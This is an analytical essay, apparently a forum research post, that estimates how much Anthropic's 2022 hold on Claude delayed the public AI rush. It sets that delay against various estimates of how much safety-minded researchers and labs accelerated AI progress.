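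Dario Amodei's claim that the world probably gained a few months is about this awakening. Whether he is right depends on when Anthropic could have launched Claude and how much attention a little-known start-up would have attracted. OpenAI may also have rushed ChatGPT out because it had heard about Claude, which would complicate his claim.

### How Anthropic explained the decision

On 8 March 2023, the week before it released Claude, Anthropic first explained why it had held the model back. In a passage on capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general, it said that the first version of Claude dated from spring 2022 and that it had chosen to put safety research first. Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It said it was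 now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei has since described the decision in stronger terms. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it was unsure it wanted to start a race. In February 2026 he gave the race as the main reason. He told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely, so it waited until another company went first, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The AI Tsunami Is Here* (2026). Kamath had just told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and Amodei offered the delay as evidence that Anthropic acts on its principles.

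In the same interview, Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang" and added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. He more likely meant that a few companies knew this when the public did not than that Anthropic briefly had an edge, as NDTV interpreted it. The public can only find this out once, so no lab could get the same effect by holding back a model today.

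Tom Brown, another co-founder, describes the delay more as hesitation than as strategy. On a 2025 podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said that Anthropic had a version of Claude running in Slack, a workplace chat service, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. According to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, the founders did not know whether launching it would be good for the world and had not thought much about how to achieve the company's aims. Brown also thinks they waited too long to build the systems needed to serve customers.

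These accounts can all be true, but Amodei states the motive more clearly each time he tells the story, possibly with the benefit of hindsight, since ChatGPT had shown that a chatbot could start a race. Still, he probably didn't invent the motive afterwards. Gwern recalls coming away from a long conversation with him in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research, let someone else release first, and offer the public only its second-best model. The investor Dustin Moskovitz had a similar impression. Some Anthropic employees have since said this was never an explicit commitment, though it may have been what the company was generally trying to do.

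Amodei says holding back Claude was very expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied such "costly signals", which are credible because the sender stands to lose something. Helen Toner, who worked there and also sat on OpenAI's board, used the Claude hold as an example and contrasted it with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Willingness to make a large sacrifice would be good evidence that Anthropic was not delaying Claude for commercial reasons, but the size of the loss is weak evidence of that willingness, because the founders gave up far more than they expected to. Brown said that before ChatGPT, they had no idea a chatbot would be such a big deal.

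### How long the hold lasted

The dates for the first working Claude range from about March to August 2022. The conversation with Brown includes a figure of nine months before ChatGPT, which would be the start of March, but Brown later seems to place the Slack version in the summer. Anthropic dates the first working Claude to spring. At least one outside chronology lists the first internal version as finishing training in August.

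When the hold ended depends on what one wants to measure. Anthropic released Claude to a limited group of customers on 14 March 2023, but ChatGPT had drawn the public's attention to AI three and a half months earlier.

| When Claude first worked | Time until ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | Time until Claude's release (14 March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of March 2022 | 9 months | 12.5 months |
| End of May 2022 | 6 months | 9.5 months |
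| Mid-July 2022 | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| End of August 2022 | 3 months | 6.5 months |

Anthropic therefore went without a public product for between six and a half months and a year. But only the delay before ChatGPT's release can have slowed the field much. From December, rivals already knew from ChatGPT that people wanted a chatbot, so keeping Claude private for another three and a half months only meant one fewer product on the market. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on the same day that Claude came out.

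Anthropic had also stopped holding Claude back on principle by then. Amodei says Anthropic decided it could release its own chatbot once another company had released one. Anthropic presumably spent the rest of the wait preparing the launch, as any company would have had to.

It is unclear whether his figure of roughly six months counts back from ChatGPT's release or from Claude's. The first would mean Claude was ready at the end of May, which fits Anthropic's account. The second would mean it was ready only in mid-September, so holding it back delayed the awakening by two and a half months at most.

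### When Anthropic could have launched

Claude worked in Slack, but Brown said that if Anthropic had tried to launch it in 2022, the company would not have had the infrastructure to serve it. Anthropic lacked that infrastructure partly because it was unsure whether to launch, so the hold may still account for some of the delay. A company set on releasing a chatbot would have started building it in the spring or earlier.

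Anthropic's actual launch is a rough guide to how long an earlier one would have taken. By Amodei's account, the company felt free to go ahead once ChatGPT was released, and it offered Claude to its first customers three and a half months later. If it had needed the same time in 2022, a model that first worked at the start of March could have launched in mid-June, five and a half months before ChatGPT. A model that first worked at the end of May could have launched in mid-September, two and a half months before ChatGPT. One from the end of August would have launched after ChatGPT, so the hold would have delayed nothing.

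Preparation could have taken longer because Anthropic was a smaller company in early 2022 and was still learning how to make its models behave. In December 2022 it published constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow a written set of principles, and a cautious business might have waited for something like that before releasing its chatbot to the public. Preparation could also have taken less time if Anthropic had begun before the model was finished.

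If Anthropic's spring date is right, then without the hold Claude could have launched two and a half to five and a half months before ChatGPT. Three months is a reasonable middle estimate, because the later dates for Claude would give less time.

### Whether Claude would have had ChatGPT's effect

Amodei's claim assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT. He said in 2025 that Anthropic "arguably" had the chance to seize the ChatGPT moment. But Anthropic did not look likely to have such an impact in 2022. It had started with seven co-founders, and about 25 people from OpenAI had joined within a few months. Brown said it did not seem likely to succeed at all, compared with a rival that had a billion dollars and far more famous staff.

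ChatGPT spread quickly with little promotion, which suggests that a good chatbot from an obscure company might have done so too. OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview". Willison (2023) quotes an account from The Atlantic in which many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

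However, ChatGPT could spread by word of mouth only because anyone could use it and OpenAI could keep it running for a million users. Anthropic's first release, in March 2023, went to selected customers through an API, and the general public didn't get access until Claude 2 in July. A similar release in 2022 would have reached mainly developers. They could already build on OpenAI's language models, and that had not caused a surge of public interest in AI.

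Claude's appeal got a small test months before ChatGPT came out, when Anthropic added the early Slack version to Y Combinator's own Slack. People whose job is to spot promising technology could use it, and one of the podcast's hosts remembered it as really cool. The trial did not lead to a rush into chatbots, but it was private, and its users may have felt obliged to keep quiet.

Even if Claude had not become a hit itself, a modest launch in the summer might have provoked a larger one from OpenAI, which had more money and was already working on chatbots. How likely that was depends on how closely OpenAI was watching Anthropic.

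### Did word of Claude prompt ChatGPT?

According to Reuters reporting in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI was watching Anthropic very closely. Some OpenAI employees had been developing a "super-assistant" based on the company's best models at the time, while John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. But in mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

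People in AI safety had suspected something like this before. One forum commenter suggested, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The Reuters account deserves more confidence than that, because four people familiar with the matter described Altman's order, and one recalled the sudden pressure to "ship this in two weeks". The quiet launch also fits the account, since other staff could easily have missed a project put together so quickly.

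The sources are anonymous, though, and they spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were competing for customers and preparing rival stock market listings. Reuters attributes the super-assistant, the possible March date and Altman's order to four people each time. These may be the same four people, in which case the details do not corroborate one another. Schulman did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to launch, such as wanting to learn from misuse, as Labenz inferred.

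Rumours of Claude probably hastened ChatGPT's release, but by how much is far less certain. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and Altman might have moved sooner for some other reason. Another company could also have gone first, since others besides Anthropic and OpenAI knew what the models could do. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, Claude's existence brought the awakening forward by three and a half months. If ChatGPT would have come out around the new year anyway, the difference was only about one month.

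The rumours were that Claude existed, and OpenAI could react to that without using the model. The forum discussion includes a useful ranking of a lab's options, from least to most acceleration: build nothing, build a model in complete secrecy, build one that competitors hear about, promote it with demonstrations, or release it to the public. Anthropic avoided the last two, but it shared Claude with outsiders and failed to keep the project secret.

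### What the hold recovered

Suppose that Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022, that the launch would have drawn the same reaction as ChatGPT's, and that OpenAI would have waited until GPT-4 to release a chatbot if it hadn't heard rumours about Claude. These assumptions lead to high estimates of both the time gained by holding Claude back and the time lost by building it.

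| What Anthropic might have done | When the public awakening comes |
|---|---|
| Built Claude and released it | End of August 2022 |
| Built Claude and withheld it, as it did | 30 November 2022 |
| Never built Claude | 14 March 2023 |

Based on these dates, building and releasing Claude would have brought the awakening forward by six and a half months. Withholding it delayed the awakening by three months, so it still came three and a half months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built the model.

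Holding Claude back longer would not have recovered any more time, because OpenAI did not wait for Anthropic to release anything. Better secrecy might have recovered more, because if Altman had heard nothing in November, Anthropic could have kept the benefit of the delay without prompting the ChatGPT launch that ended it.

Anthropic had a reason to build Claude even if it didn't sell it. In its March 2023 statement, it argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that researchers need such models to study the most serious dangers. It also wrote that it must make every effort to prevent safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. If Reuters' sources are right, such acceleration had already happened. The safety research may still have been worth it, but that doesn't affect when the awakening came.

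More realistic assumptions shrink the estimates of both the delay and the acceleration. There was perhaps an even chance that a Claude launch in 2022 would have started the rush, either directly or by provoking OpenAI. Halving the three-month delay to account for this gives one and a half months, so a fair estimate is that the hold delayed the rush by one to two months, within a range of zero to about five and a half. The acceleration attributed to the rumours needs a similar discount. If OpenAI would on average have launched about halfway between its actual date and March, Claude's existence brought the rush forward by just under two months, even with the hold.

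If OpenAI hurried out a product because of a rumour, as Reuters reported, it would probably have reacted at least as strongly to a real launch of Claude in the summer. Anyone who believes this account should therefore give Anthropic more credit for withholding Claude and more blame for building it.

Amodei's figure of a "few months" is plausible if we compare withholding Claude with releasing it, though it is somewhat above the best estimate. The figure measures the delay in the public awakening, and delaying that by a month does not necessarily delay advanced AI by a month. It also leaves out the case where Anthropic had no chatbot for Altman to hear about.

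## How much acceleration is there to offset?

Nobody has measured how much people who feared advanced AI have sped up its arrival by helping to build it. The published figures are informed guesses, mostly from forum comments that people in AI safety wrote in 2023. They range from a few days to several decades.

The guesses contradict each other less than that range suggests. The smallest covers one researcher's work over four years, while the largest covers a whole community's work. Some are about when a product came out rather than when advanced AI will arrive. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon someone else would have done the same thing.

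### One researcher at OpenAI

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and did much of the early work on RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. In a footnote to his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he made a "wild" guess at how much he had accelerated AI in those years. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

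Four years is about 1,460 days, and 0.3% of that is a little over four days, so the percentage and the days are consistent. The conversion assumes that a day gained by 2020 makes powerful AI arrive a day sooner, which would be wrong if early gains compound or if later catch-up cancels them.

Christiano gave several reasons for thinking RLHF had changed little. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, that cruder fixes can deal with many obvious faults, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so he expected any progress they cause by accident to be a small share of the total.

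He was judging his own work and had an obvious reason to find it harmless. But in the discussion under the post, he said the big argument against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all, rather than that they had developed RLHF, which was the charge he was answering. His estimate of a few days includes his own part in that training.

### The release of ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly underrating RLHF. He saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year without causing a comparable rush. Anthropic was the only other lab with a similar training process, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, and that ordinary people could talk to ChatGPT directly and try it much more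 easily. He expected a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

Their argument led to the most explicit calculation behind any of these guesses. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable. He said people had underestimated language models and would have realized it soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He asked how much Habryka thought the world would invest in AI in 2023.

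Habryka's answer was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion a year, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product in years, had to account for only 8–20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion.

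Much of the disagreement was settled by the size of the total, since $10 billion is only 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra investment lasted only one year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks overall.

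If progress rose in proportion to spending, 2–5% more investment for a year would produce about one to two and a half extra weeks of progress. Christiano's figure for a single year is lower, which implies that extra money buys less progress than the money before it. That is plausible when chips and skilled researchers are scarce.

Habryka accepted the percentages but guessed that each dollar of ChatGPT's $10 billion shortened timelines three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI spending. He expected a good part of the money to go to companies trying to build general AI, whereas much AI spending goes to applications that do little to bring it closer. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and including this raised his estimate to roughly 8–16 weeks.

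The total is probably the weakest number in the calculation. Another commenter doubted that the big technology companies could use that much money in one year, and suggested about $50 billion for all of them. Against that base, $10 billion is a 20% increase, and Christiano's conversion rate would give eight to ten weeks of acceleration without any multiplier. But the smaller total would also leave out much of the spending that Habryka's multiplier was meant to discount, so applying both would partly double-count the correction. The $10 billion looks low in hindsight. Amazon alone later invested $8 billion in Anthropic, although ChatGPT can't have caused all of that.

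Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. If ChatGPT accelerated AI by 8–16 weeks, RLHF accounts for at least 4–8 weeks, far more than the few days Christiano estimated for all his own work at OpenAI. RLHF had many contributors, so both estimates could be right, but only if Christiano's share of it was small or others would soon have done the same work without him.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot later provided some evidence that RLHF mattered more than Christiano believed. Bing was much more erratic than ChatGPT, and a commenter in the same discussion considered it unfit to be a commercial product. But this evidence depends on a guess by Gwern, which the commenter relied on, that Microsoft trained Bing on examples of conversations and launched it without RLHF.

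Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT also imply different views of how much an earlier public awakening speeds up advanced AI. If GPT-4 would otherwise have caused the awakening, as Christiano expected, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT sped up advanced AI by one to four weeks is then 7% to 27% of that shift, and Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is 53% to 107% of it.

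### The existence of Anthropic

In mid-2023 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, published a playbook for reducing AI risk that suggested, among other things, building a successful, careful AI lab. A commenter objected that a lab at the frontier pressures its rivals to hurry. The commenter guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months and led to two significant product features that would not have appeared otherwise.

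The argument depended on how few companies were near the frontier. The commenter said Google had not yet released a serious competitor, which left only OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer at the level of ChatGPT, and later at that of GPT-4 without plug-ins or a tool for running code. Most of the three-to-five-month estimate rested on the belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic.

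The Reuters account of ChatGPT's rushed launch supports the first half of that belief, though by the estimate above, Claude's existence brought the awakening forward by just under two months. The part about GPT-4 has less support, because GPT-4 came out in the month OpenAI had reportedly been considering for its release before it heard the rumours.

Karnofsky replied that a product arriving some months early does not make advanced AI arrive equally early. The commenter answered that the effect could be even larger, because each release attracts money and talent that speed up the next. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but his objection is still a good one. The figure of three to five months is best read as an upper estimate, because it assumes that advanced AI arrives earlier by the same amount as the products did.

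In 2024 simeon_c, a forum user from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's Claude 3. simeon_c guessed that the model would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months, with a possibly larger effect on timelines. The reasoning in the two comments is so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

### Safety-minded staff at OpenAI

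Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a much larger guess in a 2023 discussion about whether a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI had done more harm than good. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. One participant imagined that it had made the race 0.001% faster (less than an hour over ten years) and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, which would be an extremely good trade-off. Another thought the true speed-up was probably much greater, and a third leaned towards thinking that even a 0.1% speed-up (less than four days over ten years) would outweigh the extra focus on alignment.

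Greenblatt thought the grant money mattered little compared with the people. Many OpenAI staff came from effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways to do good, or from longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. He guessed that their work at OpenAI had shortened timelines by six months to three years, though he said he tended to guess higher than other people he talked to. He also said that the grant was not the reason most of these staff worked there.

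Greenblatt did not explain how he reached his figure, but it can be compared with Christiano's. If each person brought advanced AI forward by four days, it would take about 45 people to reach six months and about 270 to reach three years. Christiano ranked fewer than 100 people in the field as more influential than himself, so the upper end of Greenblatt's range requires a few people at OpenAI to have had many times Christiano's influence. The lower end is easier to reconcile with Christiano's guess, although adding people's effects together ignores how much they depended on one another.

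### Were Anthropic's founders accelerationists?

The people most likely to have had such influence are probably those who led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, several of whom later founded Anthropic. In 2025 a critic from within the AI safety community argued that they had in effect been moderate accelerationists, who significantly sped up AI and gave flawed reasons why this would make it safer.

Much of the critic's case concerns what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 a group that included most of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws, which showed competitors how much they could gain from building larger models. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a computer with ten thousand of the most powerful chips available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at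 once to train GPT-3. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot, and some of his colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually.

Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company could use its lead to make the model safe. A release delay was thus part of the original argument for going faster. OpenAI did scale up quickly, but it gave up most of the delay that was supposed to justify doing so. It offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper, apparently against Amodei's wishes.

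This could have moved timelines by weeks or by years, depending on what other companies would have done otherwise. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models. But Hao found that leaders at Google and Meta resisted their researchers' requests for a similar effort until ChatGPT alarmed them. Even OpenAI might not have had the money without its earlier models. In April 2019 its researchers showed an enlarged version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the main sceptic of Microsoft's planned $1 billion investment. He was impressed enough for the deal to go ahead.

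From this history, the critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The critic also says that scaling up GPT so quickly and founding a competitor each shortened timelines so much that nothing else the founders did could compensate.

The history is good evidence that Amodei and his colleagues sped up OpenAI, but it does not show by how much. Alec Radford had created the first GPT, and Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Altman also supported scaling up, so OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 a little later without the future founders of Anthropic. The critic concedes that others shared responsibility and that the critique is one-sided. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong, but did not go through them in detail.

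Bringing ChatGPT forward by a few years may also have brought advanced AI forward by less than that. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so a company that started later could have moved faster.

The same problem applies to Anthropic's early backers, since others might have funded the company without them. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in its first funding round, says the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. If so, his money did little to speed up AI, even if Anthropic itself sped it up.

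### The wider community

The largest figures come from a discussion about closing a shared workspace in Berkeley. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had opened it in 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) includes some of the internal messages that explained the decision. One said that ideas about alignment, and the communities around them, had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its writer thought the effect on timelines had been "quite large" and, though very uncertain, would have felt better about a world without the three labs.

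A commenter asked whether this meant an acceleration of six months to four years, or of more than a decade, and argued for the lower range. The commenter said that people who took general AI seriously started companies early and persuaded investors to pay for experiments that would otherwise have seemed absurd. Without them, video games and other industries would still have kept demand for better chips high. As chips became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, and eventually one of them would have convinced investors that the approach was promising. The commenter doubted that the communities had given AI research a ten-year head start, but argued that even if they had, general AI would have arrived less than four years later without them, because researchers would have had better hardware from the beginning.

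One participant replied that an average speed-up of ten years seemed extreme. They put the chance that people close to the community had sped up AI development by more than a decade at about 3%, because by then computing would have become cheap enough for someone else to try. Another thought the speed-up was about five years. A third had thought people were talking about 10 to 40 years, and would not have given up the entire history of LessWrong, where many people first learned of the alignment problem, to avoid a speed-up of just five.

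Estimates of 10 to 40 years of acceleration are very hard to defend. If advanced AI arrived in 2030, they would mean that it would have arrived between 2040 and 2070 without this community. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and many leading AI scientists had no connection to LessWrong. For a delay that long, these researchers would all have had to overlook a public technique while the hardware for it became cheaper every year.

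In July 2026, a LessWrong participant argued, without giving numbers, that safety researchers make up a small part of the people advancing AI but a much larger part of those making it safe, so their effect on safety probably matters more. The participant accepted that the community had accelerated AI in the past, when few others took general AI seriously, but expected new recruits to speed it up little further now that the leading labs all pursue it.

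Another participant replied that counting researchers leaves out the safety community's largest contribution, which was helping to create the labs. If founding OpenAI and Anthropic counts as capabilities work, this participant argued, the community did a very significant share of that work in the previous decade. The participant also doubted that the effect had faded, because people who think independently about where AI is going produce ideas that others follow. In this view, Anthropic had caught up with or even overtaken its older rivals partly because its staff took such ideas seriously.

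### Why the guesses range from days to years

| Who made the guess | What it covers | What comes sooner | By how much | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Advanced AI | A few days | Judgement of his rank in the field |
| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 1–4 weeks | Extra investment, plus judgement |
| Habryka, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 8–16 weeks | The same, with a multiplier of 3–5 and a chance of a much worse race |
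| Commenter on Karnofsky's playbook, 2023 | Anthropic's existence | Advanced AI | 3–5 months | Earlier dates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| simeon_c, 2024 | The release of Claude 3 | OpenAI's next models | About 3 months | Pressure from competition |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Safety-minded staff at OpenAI | Advanced AI | 6 months to 3 years | No derivation given |
| Critic of Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | History of rival companies' decisions |
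| Commenters on the Lightcone post, 2023 | The wider community | Advanced AI | Under 4 years to about 5 years; one mention of 10–40 | Arguments about hardware and early investment |

Unsurprisingly, the estimate for one person's work is in days and the estimate for a whole community's is in years. Adding up the column would count the same acceleration several times, because Christiano was one of the safety-minded staff in Greenblatt's estimate, and those staff belonged to the wider community.

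Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is at least twice Christiano's. Christiano attributed their disagreement to a difference in outlook, which calculations about investment can't settle. He thinks fundamentals, such as better hardware and the obvious usefulness of the technology, largely determine when things happen, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular people and decisions.

How soon someone else would have acted limits most of these figures. If Google would have launched an equally exciting chatbot three months after ChatGPT, then OpenAI brought the awakening forward by at most three months. People who think progress compounds would dispute this limit, because they think an early start speeds up everything after it. But a late start can also speed up later progress, because chips are cheaper by then and there is more to copy from neighbouring fields.

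Timing matters for the same reason. Karnofsky said he had worried more in mid-2022 about a new lab accelerating AI than he did a year later, after ChatGPT had started the rush into AI. Scaling up GPT-3 in 2020, when leaders elsewhere were unconvinced of the approach, probably shortened timelines more than a similar effort would have in 2023.

Both men guessing also had a stake in the answer. Christiano was assessing his own career. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right. Their guesses still have some value, but they could easily err in opposite directions.

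Greenblatt's guess has the most suitable scope for comparison with the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, since it covers many of the people who worried about releasing GPT-2 and later founded Anthropic. The geometric midpoint of his range is about 15 months. Two considerations suggest a slightly lower estimate: he tends to guess higher than others, and other leaders at OpenAI also supported scaling. About one year is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the acceleration caused by safety-minded staff at OpenAI, though anything from a few months to three years is defensible. Anthropic's existence may have added a month or two by hastening ChatGPT's release. These estimates exclude most of what Anthropic has done since 2023, including any acceleration it caused by catching up with its rivals.

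## How far does a month of release delay slow AI progress?

Karnofsky and the commenter who blamed Anthropic for three to five months of acceleration disagreed about how much sooner an early product brings transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did).

How much a release delay slows AI progress depends on the same dispute, since a delay makes a product late instead of early. Karnofsky thought that shifting a release by a month shifts AI progress by less than a month, and the commenter thought it shifts progress by more.

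### Can three months become more than three?

Compounding gains, the commenter's main reason, preserve a head start but don't lengthen it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending tripled every year and the whole boom had started three months later, spending on any given date would be about 24% lower. The shortfall in dollars would grow every year, but spending would reach each level exactly three months late.

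Karnofsky made much the same point without numbers. He wrote that launches and demonstrations that attract money and talent will almost certainly happen before transformative AI, so he couldn't see how having them all three months sooner would make it arrive more than three months sooner.

A delay could gain more only if the early release caused something that would otherwise never have happened, such as a lasting rivalry. Habryka gives a small chance that ChatGPT made the race much worse, which would be an effect of this kind. But GPT-4 came out 15 weeks later and would probably have alarmed Google too, so ChatGPT more likely changed when the rivalry began than whether it did.

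Karnofsky also had reasons to expect a slowdown of less than three months. He imagined that OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 on its actual release date. Research and scaling would have continued, mostly at companies that were already active and could afford to go at nearly full speed for a few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable.

How much the delay mattered depends on what limits investment. If ChatGPT generated all the excitement the field could absorb, only time limited how fast money and people came in afterwards, and a month of release delay slows progress by a full month. If investors respond to how good the best visible AI is, GPT-4 would have brought investment to the same level anyway, and ChatGPT's release date hardly matters. Karnofsky expected the truth to lie between the two, partly because image generators such as Midjourney were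 attracting investors at the same time. He added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed attention from policymakers, which offsets some of the benefit of delay for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI.

His claim about full speed is the weakest part of his argument. Google had plenty of money in 2022, but Hao found that its leaders resisted a large effort on language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. ChatGPT's release changed how rich companies used money they already had. Still, by prolonging Google's reluctance, a delay could have gained at most the 15 weeks until GPT-4, and only if Google would otherwise have spent them working much harder on language models.

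### What a release contributes

A release speeds up the field in several ways, and a hold affects each of them differently.

| What a release brings | What a hold does to it |
|---|---|
| Revenue and investment | Postpones most of it, though some sales never happen |
| New talent | Postpones it |
| Reactions from rivals | Postpones them, unless rivals hear about the model anyway |
| Data from users | Postpones it, though staff and testers supply some |
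| Ideas and weights that others can copy | Postpones them only if the lab also keeps its methods secret |
| Help with outsiders' AI research | Blocks it for as long as the hold lasts |

The clearest real loss from a delay is to research outside the lab. If a model comes out in July instead of June, researchers who would have used it to work faster in June lose that month's speedup. Most of the other benefits still arrive, a month later.

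Money matters because it buys computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links computing power to the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a given percentage increase in training compute came with a roughly constant percentage increase in the time horizon. In the paper's forecasting model, halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

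If a lab's computing budget triples every year and sales of the withheld model would have paid for a tenth of it, a two-month delay would lose the lab roughly 1.7% of a year's computing power, or five or six days of growth. The loss would be smaller if the lab could borrow against the coming launch. The delay would also slow the field as a whole by less, because other labs would keep their budgets.

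New talent takes longer to have an effect. Someone who decides to enter the field because of a new chatbot may need a year or more to become useful, and a two-month release delay postpones that contribution by two months at most. User data mainly helps the lab that collects it. OpenAI used complaints from ChatGPT users to make GPT-4 more accurate, and a lab that already has one popular product can collect such data while it delays the next one.

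Delaying one model relieves only part of the pressure a lab puts on its rivals, because they may also react to the lab's existence. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's presence still puts some pressure on OpenAI to release sooner. Even a company with no fear of catastrophe has ordinary reasons to delay a launch, such as bugs and security holes, but it will leave more of them unfixed if it might lose customers to a competitor. The post says this affects timelines "at least a little", but not much.

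### How GPT-3 spread

The best evidence on copying comes from Ben Cottier, who studied how models similar to GPT-3 spread between organisations. He interviewed people who had trained such models and estimated how much time they had gained or lost because of particular pieces of information.

| Information | Who it affected | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's published training settings | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | 2 weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |
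| GPT-3's unpublished training code | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's unpublished training code | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Lack of large, ready-made datasets | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | Google and DeepMind | 6 months saved | 1–18 months |

EleutherAI worked on GPT-NeoX-20B for about 14 months, mostly with part-time contributors. The published settings therefore shortened the project by about 3%, and the missing code lengthened it by roughly a sixth. Meta had more experienced engineers and lost less time. These estimates are one researcher's judgements and have wide ranges, but few others are tied to particular projects.

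Access to the finished weights seems to have mattered less to the leading labs. The first open model as good as GPT-3 came out about two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. Cottier thought that even releasing the weights immediately would have done little to help others train new models, because they mainly lacked computing power and skilled people. He expected open weights to help more with adapting existing models to particular tasks, and estimated the gain there from two open models at about half a month.

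The largest estimate in the table, by far, is for the knowledge that GPT-3 existed. In Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a researcher who had trained large models said that GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said more cautiously that it "did add an organizational push". Cottier settled on six months but could not tell how much of that speedup came from inside knowledge, from the paper, or from the excitement that followed.

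The excitement about GPT-3, at least, came from letting people use it. For six weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out, Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July, when people with early access began posting examples of it writing software, and peaked in the week of 19 July. If OpenAI had withheld access for longer, most people would have kept ignoring the published result.

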